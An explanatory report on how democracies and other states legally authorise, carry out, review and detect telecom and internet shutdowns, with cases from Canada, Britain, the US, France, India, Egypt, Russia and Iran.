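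Canada's power is the newest. The government introduced it in June 2022 as Bill C-26, which died when Parliament was prorogued, according to Mondaq. The Parliament of Canada's *C-8* (2025) shows that it returned as Bill C-8 and became law on 15 June 2026. The Government of Canada's *An Act respecting cyber security* (2026) lets the industry minister order telecoms companies to stop serving "any specified person", including another telecoms company. The order must be necessary to secure the telecommunications system against a threat, and reasonable given how serious the threat is. The minister must also consult the public safety minister and consider the effects on telecoms services and privacy.

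The Canadian act has limits that the British section lacks. The effects of lawful expression, persuasion and political debate do not count as interference with the system, so a minister could not cut off a protest movement for organising online. An individual's service can be suspended only to counter a technical threat. An AI company might still qualify as a "specified person". If attackers were using its model against Canadian networks, the minister could try to make carriers stop serving the company.

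Critics of the bill objected that the minister could cut someone off and forbid anyone to disclose the order, as reported in The Deep Dive's *Critics Slam Bill C-8's Power To Shut Down Anyone's Telco Service*. The act kept this secrecy power, though the minister must first consider its effect on transparency and must tell two security oversight bodies about a secret order within 90 days. A Federal Court judge can review any order, but a person named in a secret order may not know there is anything to challenge, because the minister's duty to notify the person within seven days does not apply to secret orders. The minister must also report the number of orders to Parliament each year, but the first report is not due until 2027, so it is too early to say how ministers will use the power.

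### Local cuts in London and San Francisco

On 7 July 2005 four bombs exploded on London's transport system, and so many people phoned their families that the mobile networks became congested. This was a serious problem for the emergency services, whose managers also relied on mobile phones. Britain had a system for such cases, Access Overload Control (ACCOLC), which could close a mobile network in one area to all but specially enabled phones. Only the Gold Coordinating Group, the senior officials in charge of the response, could activate it.

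The ambulance service asked the group to activate ACCOLC around Aldgate station, according to the London Assembly's 2006 inquiry. The group refused because it feared public panic and did not know whether the right people were carrying the special phones. Any rescuer without one would have lost the poor service they had.

The City of London Police still asked the operator O2, at noon, to shut out the public from its network within a kilometre of Aldgate. O2 checked the request using the official procedures, which did not include asking the Gold group. The closure lasted until 4.45 pm, and O2 estimated that several hundred thousand attempted calls failed, possibly more than a million.

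James Hart, the force's commissioner, told the inquiry that the closure had helped. An inspector at the hospital receiving casualties, for example, could not reach anyone until the closure began. Hart added that the officer responsible had not known of the Gold group's refusal, and proposed that commanders should be able to act first and have the group review the decision afterwards. The committee declined to judge whether the closure had been operationally right. It found that the police had acted outside the command structure, and said this must not happen again, because a single service cannot assess how a closure will affect the others. It recommended that operators confirm every request with the Gold group, and that the emergency services regularly check who has the special phones.

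San Francisco's transit agency, BART, cut off mobile service at four stations from 4 pm to 7 pm on 11 August 2011, according to Digital Trends. It expected a protest over a fatal shooting by its police, and BART (2011) explained that the organisers planned to coordinate by phone and that crowded platforms would be dangerous. BART did not need an operator's help because it could turn off the power to underground equipment, and an AT&T representative said that no carrier had been involved, as reported in Mother Jones' *Getting Around BART's Cell Service Shutdown* (2011). The protest did not take place.

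*No More Cell Phone Censorship on BART*, an ACLU article (Ozer, 2011), describes BART as the first known US government agency to block mobile service to disrupt a political protest. When protesters returned on 15 August, BART left mobile service on, and civil liberties groups backed away from their threats to sue, according to *SF protests go on without new wireless shutdowns* (Elias, 2011). The dispute therefore produced no court ruling. The FCC's chairman promised guidance on when authorities may interrupt service and suggested that the bar was high, according to *FCC Seeks Comment on Intentional Wireless Service Interruptions* (Broadcasting & Cable). The agency asked for public comments in 2012.

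British police used a similar shortcut in April 2019, when climate protesters planned to disrupt the London Underground. The British Transport Police asked Transport for London to switch off the Wi-Fi in its stations, according to Computer Weekly's *TfL suspends Wi-Fi service as Extinction Rebellion spreads* (2019). It was off for 16 hours, according to the Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Greater London, United Kingdom* (2019). The police did not need a minister or section 132 because they dealt directly with the provider.

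### The US protocol for wireless shutdowns

The US government has a written procedure for shutting down mobile networks, but the public has seen very little of it. Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) sets out "a shutdown and restoration process" for commercial and private wireless networks during national crises, according to a description quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act and sued after the Department of Homeland Security released a version with most of the text blacked out.

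EPIC won in November 2013, but the judge put the order on hold while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*. The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in February 2015. It held that SOP 303 existed "to prevent crime and keep people safe", according to the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015). The government could therefore rely on exemptions for law enforcement records, including one for information that could endanger someone's life. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the Department of Homeland Security could release more of the text. Because the lawsuit was about access to a document, the judges did not have to decide when a shutdown under SOP 303 would be lawful.

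### TikTok in New Caledonia

France's government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, in May 2024 without relying on any statute. Riots had broken out there over a plan to change who could vote in the territory's elections, and several people died. Prime Minister Gabriel Attal decided on the block on 14 May, and the territory's post and telecoms office helped to implement it the next day.

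France's state of emergency law lets the interior minister interrupt online services that incite or glorify terrorism, but the government was not alleging terrorism. Attal relied instead on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine dating from the First World War that allows officials to exceed their normal powers in a crisis. Two campaign groups and several individuals challenged the block before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to the court's *TikTok in New Caledonia*, its urgent applications judge refused to suspend the block because the claimants had not shown that it would cause them immediate harm. The judge also expected the block to end soon, which La Quadrature du Net, one of the claimants, complained about in *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* (2024). Attal lifted the block on 29 May.

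The Conseil d'État's full ruling, *Ligue des droits de l'homme* (2025), came ten months later and annulled the decision. The court held that a government may block a social network without a statute only if the block is essential to deal with particularly serious events, no milder technical measure is immediately available, and the block lasts no longer than the government needs to find and introduce one. The court accepted that the riots were serious enough and that no alternative had been ready. It found the block unlawful because Attal had tied its duration only to the continuing disorder, without setting a fixed end or requiring a search for a milder measure, such as disabling some of TikTok's functions.

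Although the claimants won the case, the court rejected their larger argument. They had argued that human rights treaties allow only restrictions set by law, but the court held that its settled case law on exceptional circumstances was a foreseeable enough legal basis. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warned that the ruling could greatly broaden the executive's emergency powers. That seems right, since a future prime minister now knows how to word a block that would probably survive review.

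### Why ministers leave the powers alone

Ministers often have a less drastic tool that deals with the threat better. In 2022 the British government sent 35 providers legal notices with deadlines for removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their networks, according to Freedom House's *United Kingdom*. Suspending those providers would have cut off their customers, even though the companies could remove the equipment without shutting down. Canada's act lists 14 other kinds of order, from security plans to bans on particular products, so its minister will probably rarely need to suspend a service.

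Harm to emergency communications is the best-documented reason for a refusal, because it was one of the Gold group's reasons in 2005. After the BART shutdown, the FCC noted that nearly 70% of American emergency calls came from wireless phones, according to TV Technology's *Public notice seeks comment government interruption of wireless service*. Telecoms companies raise the same objection in the Global Network Initiative and Telecommunications Industry Dialogue's *Joint Statement on Network and Service Shutdowns*. The objection applies much less to a single app. The cuts to phone service in London and San Francisco lasted a few hours, while the TikTok block lasted two weeks.

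The evidence that political pressure prevents shutdowns is more mixed. BART did not repeat its shutdown after the public outcry. According to The Local, President Macron told mayors after the 2023 riots in France that the authorities might need to "regulate or cut them off", referring to social networks, and the government then retreated from the remark. Less than a year later, his government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia. Political pressure may therefore protect people in the capital better than people in a distant territory.

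There is little evidence that democracies rarely use these powers because operators resist. Vodafone has a senior lawyer check whether each shutdown demand is lawful, and Peter Gradwell, who ran a British internet provider, told Harding that many providers would happily defy an order and argue about the fine in court. But O2 closed its network once it had validated the police request, and in New Caledonia the block was in place within a day.

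Fear of liability is an even weaker explanation for why governments rarely use these powers. Gradwell doubted that the government would want to pay compensation for a shutdown, but section 132 only lets Ofcom make the provider compensate its customers. Canada's act rules out compensation from the government. After losing the New Caledonia case, the French state had to pay the claimants a total of €9,000 in legal costs.

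Secrecy may also hide some uses of these powers. When the London Assembly's committee first asked whether anyone had activated ACCOLC, it heard only about the Gold group's refusal, and learned only later that the police had closed O2's network. If an official inquiry could initially miss a closure that blocked so many calls, the public could easily miss a smaller one. People would almost certainly notice if a city lost its internet for a day, but a secret Canadian order against one company might stay hidden for years.

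### What disuse does to a power

The London closure shows that an emergency procedure can work badly when the authorities have not prepared for it. ACCOLC depended on special phones, but the officials deciding whether to use it did not know who carried them. The request to O2 passed the official checks, so the company carried it out even though the responsible group had already refused it. A realistic exercise could have exposed both faults before the bombings.

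Courts also don't get to review a power that is never used. As long as no minister uses section 132, no judge will have to decide what counts as a threat to public safety or whether the minister must try a milder measure first. In France, the court set its three conditions only after TikTok had been blocked, so they did not help the people who had lost access.

An unused power also remains available to later governments with different aims. In 2011 the British culture department said it would act only against a very serious threat, but that assurance does not bind today's ministers, and the statute itself is worded much more loosely. A minister who wanted to cut off phones during a protest could call it a threat to public safety, much as BART did.

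## How India orders and reviews internet shutdowns

India uses its shutdown power far more than any other democracy, so its courts have had many chances to set limits. Rosson and Anthonio counted 65 shutdowns there in 2025, the fewest since 2017 according to The Wire (2026). The total since 2016 is about 920. India's rules also include safeguards that Section 706 and Britain's section 132 lack, such as a time limit on every order and review by a committee. India is therefore a good test of whether written safeguards restrain a government that wants to cut off internet access.

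### One order under the current rules

Mobile internet went off at 10 pm on 9 October 2026 within 4 km of a road crossing in central Delhi, and stayed off for 24 hours. A political group called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) had called a protest for the next day at Jantar Mantar, the city's usual protest site. The group wanted the chief election commissioner to resign over alleged irregularities in the electoral rolls, according to The Pioneer's *Internet services to be suspended in parts of central Delhi* (2026).

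The power to order internet shutdowns comes from section 20 of the Telecommunications Act 2023, which took effect in June 2024, according to Free Press Journal's *Government Can Take Control Of All Telecom Networks In Times Of Emergency*. The text in India Code (2023) lets the central government or a state government suspend telecom services during a public emergency or "in the interest of public safety", but only if it considers this "necessary or expedient" for one of several purposes, including national security, public order and preventing incitement to crime. "Expedient" is a low bar, since a measure can be expedient without being necessary.

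The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024) normally allow only a home secretary, the senior civil servant in the central home ministry or a state's home department, to sign a shutdown order. In unavoidable circumstances, a less senior official authorised by the home secretary can sign instead, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. In Delhi, the police requested the shutdown and the Union home secretary, Govind Mohan, approved it. The Delhi police answer to the home ministry, so the request and the decision came from the same part of the government.

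Whoever signs a shutdown order must first consider whether any other reasonable means would work. The order must give reasons, define the area and type of service, and last no more than 15 days. The government must publish it. A senior police officer then sends it to each company's nodal officer, an employee the company appoints to receive and carry out such orders. The rules don't specify how a company could object.

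The review committee must receive a copy of the order within 24 hours. For central orders, its members are the cabinet secretary (India's most senior civil servant) and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. State committees have a similar membership, which excludes the home secretary. The committee must meet within five days of the order and record whether the order complied with the act. If the order did not comply, the committee may set it aside. The committee does not have to hear from anyone who lost their connection or publish its findings. In the Delhi case, the committee had until about 14 October to meet, four days after the connection came back.

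Section 21 of the act also lets the central government suspend any telecom service in the interest of national security or in a war. That section does not require written reasons, and the 2024 rules do not apply to it because the government made them under section 20.

Like Canada's act, India's could reach a hosted AI model only indirectly. Section 20 covers services "to or from any person", so the government could try to make Indian carriers stop carrying an AI company's traffic.

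### The Kashmir blackout

Most of the current safeguards go back to one shutdown. On 4 August 2019, the authorities cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir valley and parts of Jammu and Ladakh. The next day, the central government began to revoke the region's constitutional autonomy. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August. According to her petition, nobody had told residents which orders the shutdown was based on. Her paper could not publish its Srinagar edition from 6 August to 11 October, and the internet was still off after 115 days.

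The rules then in force were the Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017*. They required written reasons and a review, but set no time limit and did not require the orders to be published. The government showed the court eight orders, four by regional police chiefs and four by the home department confirming them, but never produced the rest. The petitioners argued that the orders did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and were based on mere apprehension (Malik, 2022).

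The Supreme Court of India (2020) held in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* on 10 January that the constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet, so a shutdown must be necessary and proportionate. Officials must have a legitimate aim, consider the alternatives and choose the least restrictive measure. The shutdown's area and duration must match what the emergency requires, and an indefinite suspension is unlawful.

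The court also required the authorities to publish every order. The 2017 rules did not mention publication, but the court reasoned that people must be able to see an order that affects their liberty, partly so that they can challenge it. Until the government amended the rules, the court required the review committees to reconsider each suspension within seven working days of the previous review.

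The government argued that it lacked the technology to restore only some websites. The court replied that accepting this argument would give the government "a free pass to put a complete internet blockage every time". It added that the authorities should have tried to find out whether they could block only social media.

But the court did not restore anyone's connection, partly because the government had not produced all its orders and the judges did not know which were still in force. It told the authorities to review their orders, revoke any that broke the law, and consider letting people reach hospitals, banks and government websites. Withholding orders may therefore have helped the government. Law and Other Things' *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, a critical commentary, points out that the court did not penalise it for doing so.

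Bhasin's complaint about press freedom also failed. The court wanted evidence that other papers had been unable to publish, and the government said some had kept publishing. Such evidence is hard to collect during a blackout.

Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020) sums up the ruling as allowing even a complete shutdown if it is temporary, necessary and proportionate. This left the authorities in Kashmir much room to keep restrictions in place over the next year. They gradually restored access but limited mobile internet to 2G speeds. Three petitioners asked the Supreme Court of India (2020) to order 4G restored, but in May 2020 it referred the question to a committee led by the Union home secretary. In August the authorities allowed 4G in the districts of Ganderbal and Udhampur, but they kept extending the 2G limit elsewhere. The Chenab Times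 (2020) reported that an extension on 21 October ran until 12 November. 4G did not return to the whole territory until February 2021, 18 months after the blackout began and more than a year after the judgment.

### What changed after the judgment

On 10 November 2020, the government limited each suspension order to 15 days. ThePrint (2020) suggested that this could restrict the long and sometimes indefinite shutdowns in Jammu and Kashmir. But the authorities can still prolong a shutdown by issuing another order. The October extension in Kashmir ran for 22 days, so it would have needed two orders instead of one under the new limit.

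The 2024 rules kept this limit and made other changes:

| | 2017 rules, as first issued | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | No duty to publish | Government must publish the order |
| Maximum length of an order | No limit | 15 days |
| Area and type of service | No requirement | Order must define both |
| Alternatives | No requirement | Official must consider them first |
| Copy to review committee | By the next working day | Within 24 hours |
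| Committee meeting | Within five working days | Within five days |
| Committee's powers | Record its findings | Record its findings and set the order aside |

The most important addition is the review committee's power to set an order aside, because the old committees could find an order unlawful but had no express power to end it. The home secretary still decides whether to order a shutdown, and senior civil servants still review the order. PRS Legislative Research's *2024 Draft Telecom Rules on Interception, Temporary Suspension of Services* describes the same arrangement in the draft rules. The final rules do not add an outside member, such as a judge, to the committee.

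The rules also leave out the repeated reviews the court had ordered. Under the court's timetable, a 15-day suspension would probably have had a second review before it ended, but the rules require only one. They do not limit how many orders an official can issue in a row, either. In *Anuradha Bhasin* the court called repetitive orders "an abuse of power", but it was discussing a different law, section 144 of the criminal procedure code.

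### Unpublished orders and other powers

*Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) counts 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024, and finds that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders, despite their duty to do so. People in those states may therefore have no order to challenge in court.

The reviews are even harder to check. Maheshwari and Daka propose a central database of shutdown orders and review committee orders. Without one, outsiders can hardly tell whether a committee met on time or has ever found an order unlawful. The 2024 rules made publishing suspension orders an explicit duty, but they set no penalty for failing to publish and do not void unpublished orders.

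Officials can also use general public-order powers. Before 2017, local magistrates shut down the internet under section 144, which let them issue urgent orders against an expected danger. The Gujarat High Court upheld this practice in 2015, and the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal the next year. The 2017 rules gave states a dedicated procedure, but the general power survives as section 163 of a newer code. In Kashmir, officials used it to ban unauthorised VPNs, which disguise internet traffic and can get around blocks. The Wire reports that police searched phones for banned apps and arrested around 800 people. Such bans make a shutdown more effective, but they do not need a home secretary's signature and do not go to the telecom review committee.

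### Where shutdowns happen, and why

Jammu and Kashmir accounted for 50.8% of India's shutdowns from 2016 to 2025, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026). Manipur had 8.1% and Rajasthan 7.6%. In 2025 shutdowns affected 12 states and territories.

The reasons for shutdowns changed quickly between 2021 and 2025. The share prompted by protests rose from 8% to 47%, and the share linked to communal violence (between religious or ethnic groups) rose from 6% to 24%.

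State governments, including Rajasthan's, have also cut off mobile internet to stop cheating in exams. These shutdowns seem unlikely to meet the legal test, because the Supreme Court said in *Anuradha Bhasin* that a public emergency must be serious, and cheating does not endanger public safety in any ordinary sense. Exams are also planned months ahead, so officials have time to protect them in other ways, such as searching candidates for phones.

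India's share of the world's shutdowns fell from 63% in 2020 to 21% in 2025. The fall followed the judgment, which may have made some officials more cautious. But part of the fall is due to more shutdowns elsewhere, especially in Myanmar, and some Indian shutdowns may be missing from the count because the orders were not published.

### Delhi in 2026

In July, the CJP led protests in Delhi over a leaked medical entrance exam, and the government kept mobile internet off through a series of short orders. On 23 July, one order extended the suspension until 4.30 pm and a later one extended it until midnight. The repeated suspensions pushed protesters to look for other ways to communicate, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi sees its longest internet shutdown during students protest* (2026). On 2 October, the authorities ordered a 12-hour shutdown at Jantar Mantar, the second there in three months,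 according to Hindustan Times' *12-hour internet shutdown ordered at Jantar Mantar amid protest* (2026).

On 10 October, while central Delhi was already offline, Mohan approved another order. It cut off mobile internet within 500 metres of eight more sites from noon to 10 pm, according to Hindustan Times' *Not just Jantar Mantar, internet suspended at 8 other locations* (2026). The authorities also closed the gates of 57 metro stations, although the Supreme Court had told them on 9 October not to stop the metro completely.

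The court held a special hearing on Sunday 11 October. Roy reported in *Prima facie contempt case made out over Delhi Metro restrictions during protests* that the court found an apparent case of contempt over the metro restrictions and demanded responses from Mohan, the police commissioner and the head of the metro. It also barred detentions and limits on traffic or the metro except as the law allows, according to Roy (2026) in *Delhi protests*. Thapliyal (2026) reported in *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown* that a separate petition asked the court to examine the internet shutdown itself.

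Mohan apologised unconditionally to the court, according to The New Indian Express' *Delhi protests* (2026). But the government denied wilfully disobeying it (Business Standard's *Govt apologises to SC over October 10 Delhi curbs, denies wilful defiance* (2026)). It called the shutdown a proportionate response to a police warning, and asked the court to change its order so that the government could suspend the internet when necessary and lawful. The government said the suspension had covered only a 4 km radius, according to IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026). This seems to leave out the eight other sites, which were presumably outside that radius, or a second order would have been unnecessary.

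The judges considered the shutdown quickly, largely because they had already made an order about trains. Without that order, the people who lost their connection would have had to start a new case after the shutdown had ended.

### Do the safeguards work?

The government's case for shutdowns is strongest when there is a risk of communal violence. Officials argue that rumours spread by phone can set off a mob within hours, before the police can find and correct them. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about terrorism. A short, local order also does much less harm than a statewide blackout, and people with a fixed line can stay online if the order covers only mobile data. But this defence depends on shutdowns reducing violence, which researchers dispute.

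The argument is weaker for protests, now the most common reason for shutdowns. In those cases the government is often silencing its opponents, and it has an obvious interest in exaggerating the danger. The police had reason to expect a crowd in Delhi, because the organisers said they would go ahead without permission. But a circle with a 4 km radius covers about 50 square kilometres, and most of the people inside it had nothing to do with the protest. Keeping each order short also doesn't help much if officials can issue new ones repeatedly, as they did in July.

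India's safeguards have done little to stop shutdowns, as critics say, but some are better designed than others. The best is the rule that an emergency order lapses automatically unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. Nobody has to go to court to end the order, and an official who wants the shutdown to continue has a reason to meet the deadline. But an order stays in force even if officials fail to publish or review it, so they lose nothing by neglecting those duties. The government could fix this by making an order lapse if officials do not publish it at once or review it on time.

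The review would also have to happen much sooner. Five days is reasonable for a suspension that lasts two weeks, but a one-day order will have expired before the committee has to meet. Setting the order aside then would not restore anyone's connection, though a published finding that it was unlawful might make the home secretary more careful about signing the next one.

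## How a national network is cut off

To carry out an order, an operator's engineers can stop telling other networks how to reach theirs, switch off mobile data, slow connections, filter out particular services, or block everything except an approved list of sites. These methods differ in how fast they work, how precisely engineers can target them, and what they break by accident.

### Withdrawing the routes

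The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses it can deliver data to, and other networks pass the announcement on until routers around the world have the route. If an operator withdraws its announcements, those routers delete the route. The operator's cables and machines still work, but data from abroad has no path to its customers. Engineers can withdraw announcements with a few commands, whereas unplugging equipment might mean visiting sites all over the country.

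Egypt's shutdown of January 2011 took less than four hours. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed it from archived routing data in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*. At 8 pm GMT on 27 January, 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses were visible to the rest of the world. Operators withdrew 236 of them over the next two hours or so, and then about 2,500 within 20 minutes. By 11.30 pm only 176 were still visible.

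Route withdrawal is fast but hard to target, because an operator can withdraw nothing smaller than a block of addresses. Schools, embassies and government offices that used Egypt's four largest providers lost their connections on the first night, according to a report by the monitoring company Renesys that circulated on a mailing list as Infowarrior's *Egypt Leaves the Internet too*. Another provider, Noor Data Networks, seemed unaffected at first, according to CircleID (2011), a website about internet infrastructure. Observers guessed that the government had spared Noor because its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks. If so, the government also had to spare Noor's other customers. Noor's routes disappeared too on 31 January.

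When Afghanistan went offline in September 2025, routes disappeared at the same moment that devices stopped responding, according to IODA, an outage monitoring project at Georgia Tech. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, published on Schneier on Security, reports that the blackout grounded flights, interrupted banking and cut off emergency communications in areas recovering from an earthquake.

### Switching off mobile data

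Operators can shut down mobile internet in one area by disabling the base stations that serve it. Everyone in range loses service, but fixed lines keep working. Russia has used this method since May 2025, and by the end of that year it averaged about 2,000 shutdowns a month, according to Carnegie Politika (2025). The official reason is that Ukrainian drones navigate using cell towers. Access Now objects that drones do not strictly need mobile internet, and that many of the shutdowns were in places without drone attacks.

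In March 2026, mobile internet was off in central Moscow for nearly three weeks. The FSB, Russia's security service, had given operators lists of base stations to disable, according to reporting summarised in Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026). A month earlier, the lower house of parliament had approved a bill letting the FSB demand such shutdowns. Between readings, legislators changed "requests" to "demands" and deleted the requirement of a security threat, which left the FSB almost no legal conditions to meet.

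Cutting only mobile data is still highly disruptive in Russia, where mobile networks carry 50–70% of data traffic, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026). In Moscow, couriers stopped working and card terminals in shops and cafes failed, according to Zair-Bek's *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia* (2026). A Krasnodar resident told Mediazona that a friend who could not order a taxi set off to walk ten kilometres home at night.

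A planned shutdown can come with a warning. In October 2026, Russia's digital ministry announced that mobile internet might be restricted inside Moscow's Third Ring Road during three days of summit meetings, according to CNews' *В центре Москвы начались проблемы с мобильным интернетом. Они продлятся три дня* (2026).

### Throttling and filtering

Throttling takes effect as soon as an operator changes a speed limit in its equipment. The operator can apply the limit to a whole network or, with filtering equipment, to one app. Russia's regulator was throttling WhatsApp nationwide by late November 2025. Video and calls, including those of doctors and businesses, usually fail first, while short text messages may still get through. Users may mistake throttling for an ordinary fault, which makes it easier for a government to deny.

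Filtering means dropping data that matches a rule. The simplest rule is a list of addresses, which operators can load quickly, but blocking addresses can also cut off unrelated services that use the same hosting company. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, Telegram kept moving between addresses at large cloud companies. The regulator blacklisted millions of addresses belonging to firms such as Amazon, which knocked out internet-connected water boilers, among other things. It eventually gave up. A government trying to block a foreign AI model that runs in a shared cloud could cause similar damage.

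Operators can also block sites by name. Before a phone can reach a website, it must look up the site's address in a directory, and the operator can set the directory to return an error as if the site did not exist. This is more precise than blocking addresses but easier to avoid. In February 2026, Russia removed YouTube, Facebook and WhatsApp from its national directory, but people could switch to a foreign directory in their device's settings.

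A third kind of filter examines the content. *Censorship in the Wild* (2014) analysed leaked logs from seven filtering machines in Syria and found that keyword rules blocked many requests unrelated to sensitive subjects.

Under a 2019 law, every internet provider in Russia now has deep packet inspection equipment, which can recognise an app by its traffic pattern even if the app changes address. The regulator controls the equipment directly and providers cannot alter it, so a company's lawyers cannot question an order before it takes effect. Courts have fined providers whose traffic bypassed the equipment. But the equipment cannot always handle the volume of traffic, so blocked sites sometimes become reachable. The government plans to increase its capacity two and a half times by 2030.

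Filters can also cause a blackout. On the night of 19 February 2011, Libya's routes disappeared for about an hour and then returned, but the country stayed offline until morning. Dainotti and colleagues concluded that the authorities had probably set up a packet filter during that hour and restored the routes once it worked.

### Iran's blackouts

The table shows how Iran's government refined these methods. It draws on IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), durations from Georgia Tech, and two accounts of the 2026 war: IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) and Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026).

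| Shutdown | Length | Main method | What stayed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019, protests | Five to seven days | Withdrawing routes | Domestic network, for most people |
| September–October 2022, protests | About 100 hours over two weeks | Cutting mobile networks at night | Fixed lines |
| June 2025, war with Israel | Two to four days | Filtering, with routes left in place | Approved services |
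| January 2026, protests | Nearly 20 days | Filtering, with routes left in place | Almost nothing at first |
| From 28 February 2026, war with the US and Israel | 88 days | Filtering, with routes left in place | Domestic network, plus wider access for a chosen few |

Iran's domestic network lets people inside the country use Iranian services while the connection to the rest of the world is down. In 2019, providers cut their international connections at different times and in different ways, so the shutdown was gradual. The night-time cuts of 2022 did less economic damage because offices and homes kept their fixed lines.

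By June 2025, the government could leave the routes in place and let through only approved traffic. But the shutdown of 8 January 2026 also took down the domestic network and the SIM cards that were supposed to keep working, and even landline calls became intermittent. Project Ainita, a digital rights group, thought the authorities had rushed the shutdown.

In the war that began in February, the government avoided this mistake by keeping the domestic network up. On 14 April it introduced "Internet Pro", which gave state bodies and authorised businesses unfiltered access to the global internet, while everyone else remained on the domestic network. The shutdown lasted more than four times as long as January's, probably in part because the people the government most needed could stay online.

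### Russia's approved list

Under an approved list, operators block every service except those on the list, so anything officials forget to add stops working. Russia introduced its list in September 2025 with 57 sites, including banks, state media, the government services portal and large online shops. By November 2026 the list had more than 900 services, and the digital minister said operators had almost reached the technical limit for expanding it, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

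The whitelist is incomplete and unreliable. The ministry publishes no single version, and the services that work vary by operator and region, according to Aris (2026) in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*. In late July, Sberbank, the country's largest bank, would not load on any of the four main operators, although it is one of the services the list is supposed to keep available.

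The list also lets through banned sites that share addresses with approved ones. In August the ministry told hosting companies to move approved sites into separate blocks of addresses, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). The provider of a hosted AI model could run an approved list much more accurately, because its customers log in, so it could keep a hospital's account open while closing others.

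The list also gives the authorities power over the companies on it. The FSB demanded that several large banks install surveillance equipment, and those that did not lost their place on the list.

Aris reports that the list has made an emergency measure routine. In July 2026, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in central Russia were free of restrictions, and only about 12% were in the border regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod. The head of the operator VimpelCom has proposed restoring full access to subscribers whom an operator can confidently identify as people rather than drones. This would target the restrictions better, but ordinary access would then depend on the operator's judgement of each customer.

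### Which countries can be cut off

A government can cut off a country quickly if few companies control its international connections and the state owns or directs those companies. In 2011, Libya had only two undersea cables, both ending in Tripoli, and one state-owned operator dominated its internet. That operator withdrew 12 of the country's 13 officially registered address blocks within minutes.

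Egypt had more providers, but its undersea cable connections all ran through one building, the Ramses Exchange, which the state telecoms company controlled. According to Lantern, a maker of anti-censorship software, Dainotti and colleagues concluded that this concentration, rather than any new technical skill, made the shutdown possible.

A country with thousands of providers, such as the United States, is much harder to cut off. But having many providers offers less protection if the state has its own equipment inside each of them, as in Russia. Adding international cables also doesn't help much if they all pass through government-controlled filters. Satellite links can bypass these filters, so governments increasingly target those links.

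A country that depends on a neighbour's network can also lose its connection without any decision by its own government. A shutdown in Cameroon in 2025 disrupted the internet in the Central African Republic, according to Rosson and Anthonio.

### How outsiders detect a shutdown

Researchers abroad look for signs of unannounced shutdowns in network data. IODA compares routing data every five minutes. This would catch a shutdown like Egypt's almost immediately, but it misses filtering that leaves the routes in place. According to the Internet Society, responses from Iranian devices collapsed starting at about 16:30 UTC on 8 January 2026, while the routing data looked normal.

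IODA detected that shutdown by active probing. It sends short messages to devices in about 4.2 million blocks of addresses, at least once every ten minutes, and counts the automatic replies. Many addresses never reply, so researchers look for a fall from the usual level. In Egypt, according to Lantern, 16–17% of another project's probes got a response on normal days and 1% during the blackout. Probing can miss throttling, because a connection too slow for a video call can still answer a short message, and it cannot show who is still online. About 3% of IODA's probes to Iran still got replies in January, but these could have come from government users or been an artefact of the measurement.

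Traffic volumes are closer to what people experience. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* reported that traffic from Iran had fallen to effectively zero. But each company sees only the traffic that reaches its own services, and traffic also falls for other reasons, such as missile strikes on power stations. Volumes are especially useful for checking whether access has really returned. Responses to IODA's probes recovered sharply on 27 January as machines came back online, but many Iranians still could not use the internet as they had before, and their use of YouTube, Gmail and Google Maps remained lower than before the shutdown.

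Researchers also monitor blocks of unused addresses, known as a network telescope. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic they receive comes from infected computers, and traffic from a country drops when it goes offline. But some Egyptian computers could still send data after their routes had disappeared, so the telescope overstated how much connectivity people had. It also provides little information about networks with few infected computers.

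All these methods measure connections to the global internet. To check whether Iran's domestic network is working, IODA would need people to run tests inside the country, which the authorities could treat as sedition. Local shutdowns are also hard to detect from abroad, because disabling a few base stations barely changes national figures. This probably helps explain why Access Now had verified so few of Russia's shutdowns.

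### Why some shutdowns last for years

Restoring a connection can be as fast as cutting it. Egypt's routes began to return at 9.29 am GMT on 2 February 2011, and more than 2,500 were back 27 minutes later. Iran took longer in January 2026 because the government restored access in stages. Approved services began to return on 18 January, and the first lasting signs of wider access appeared on 24 January.

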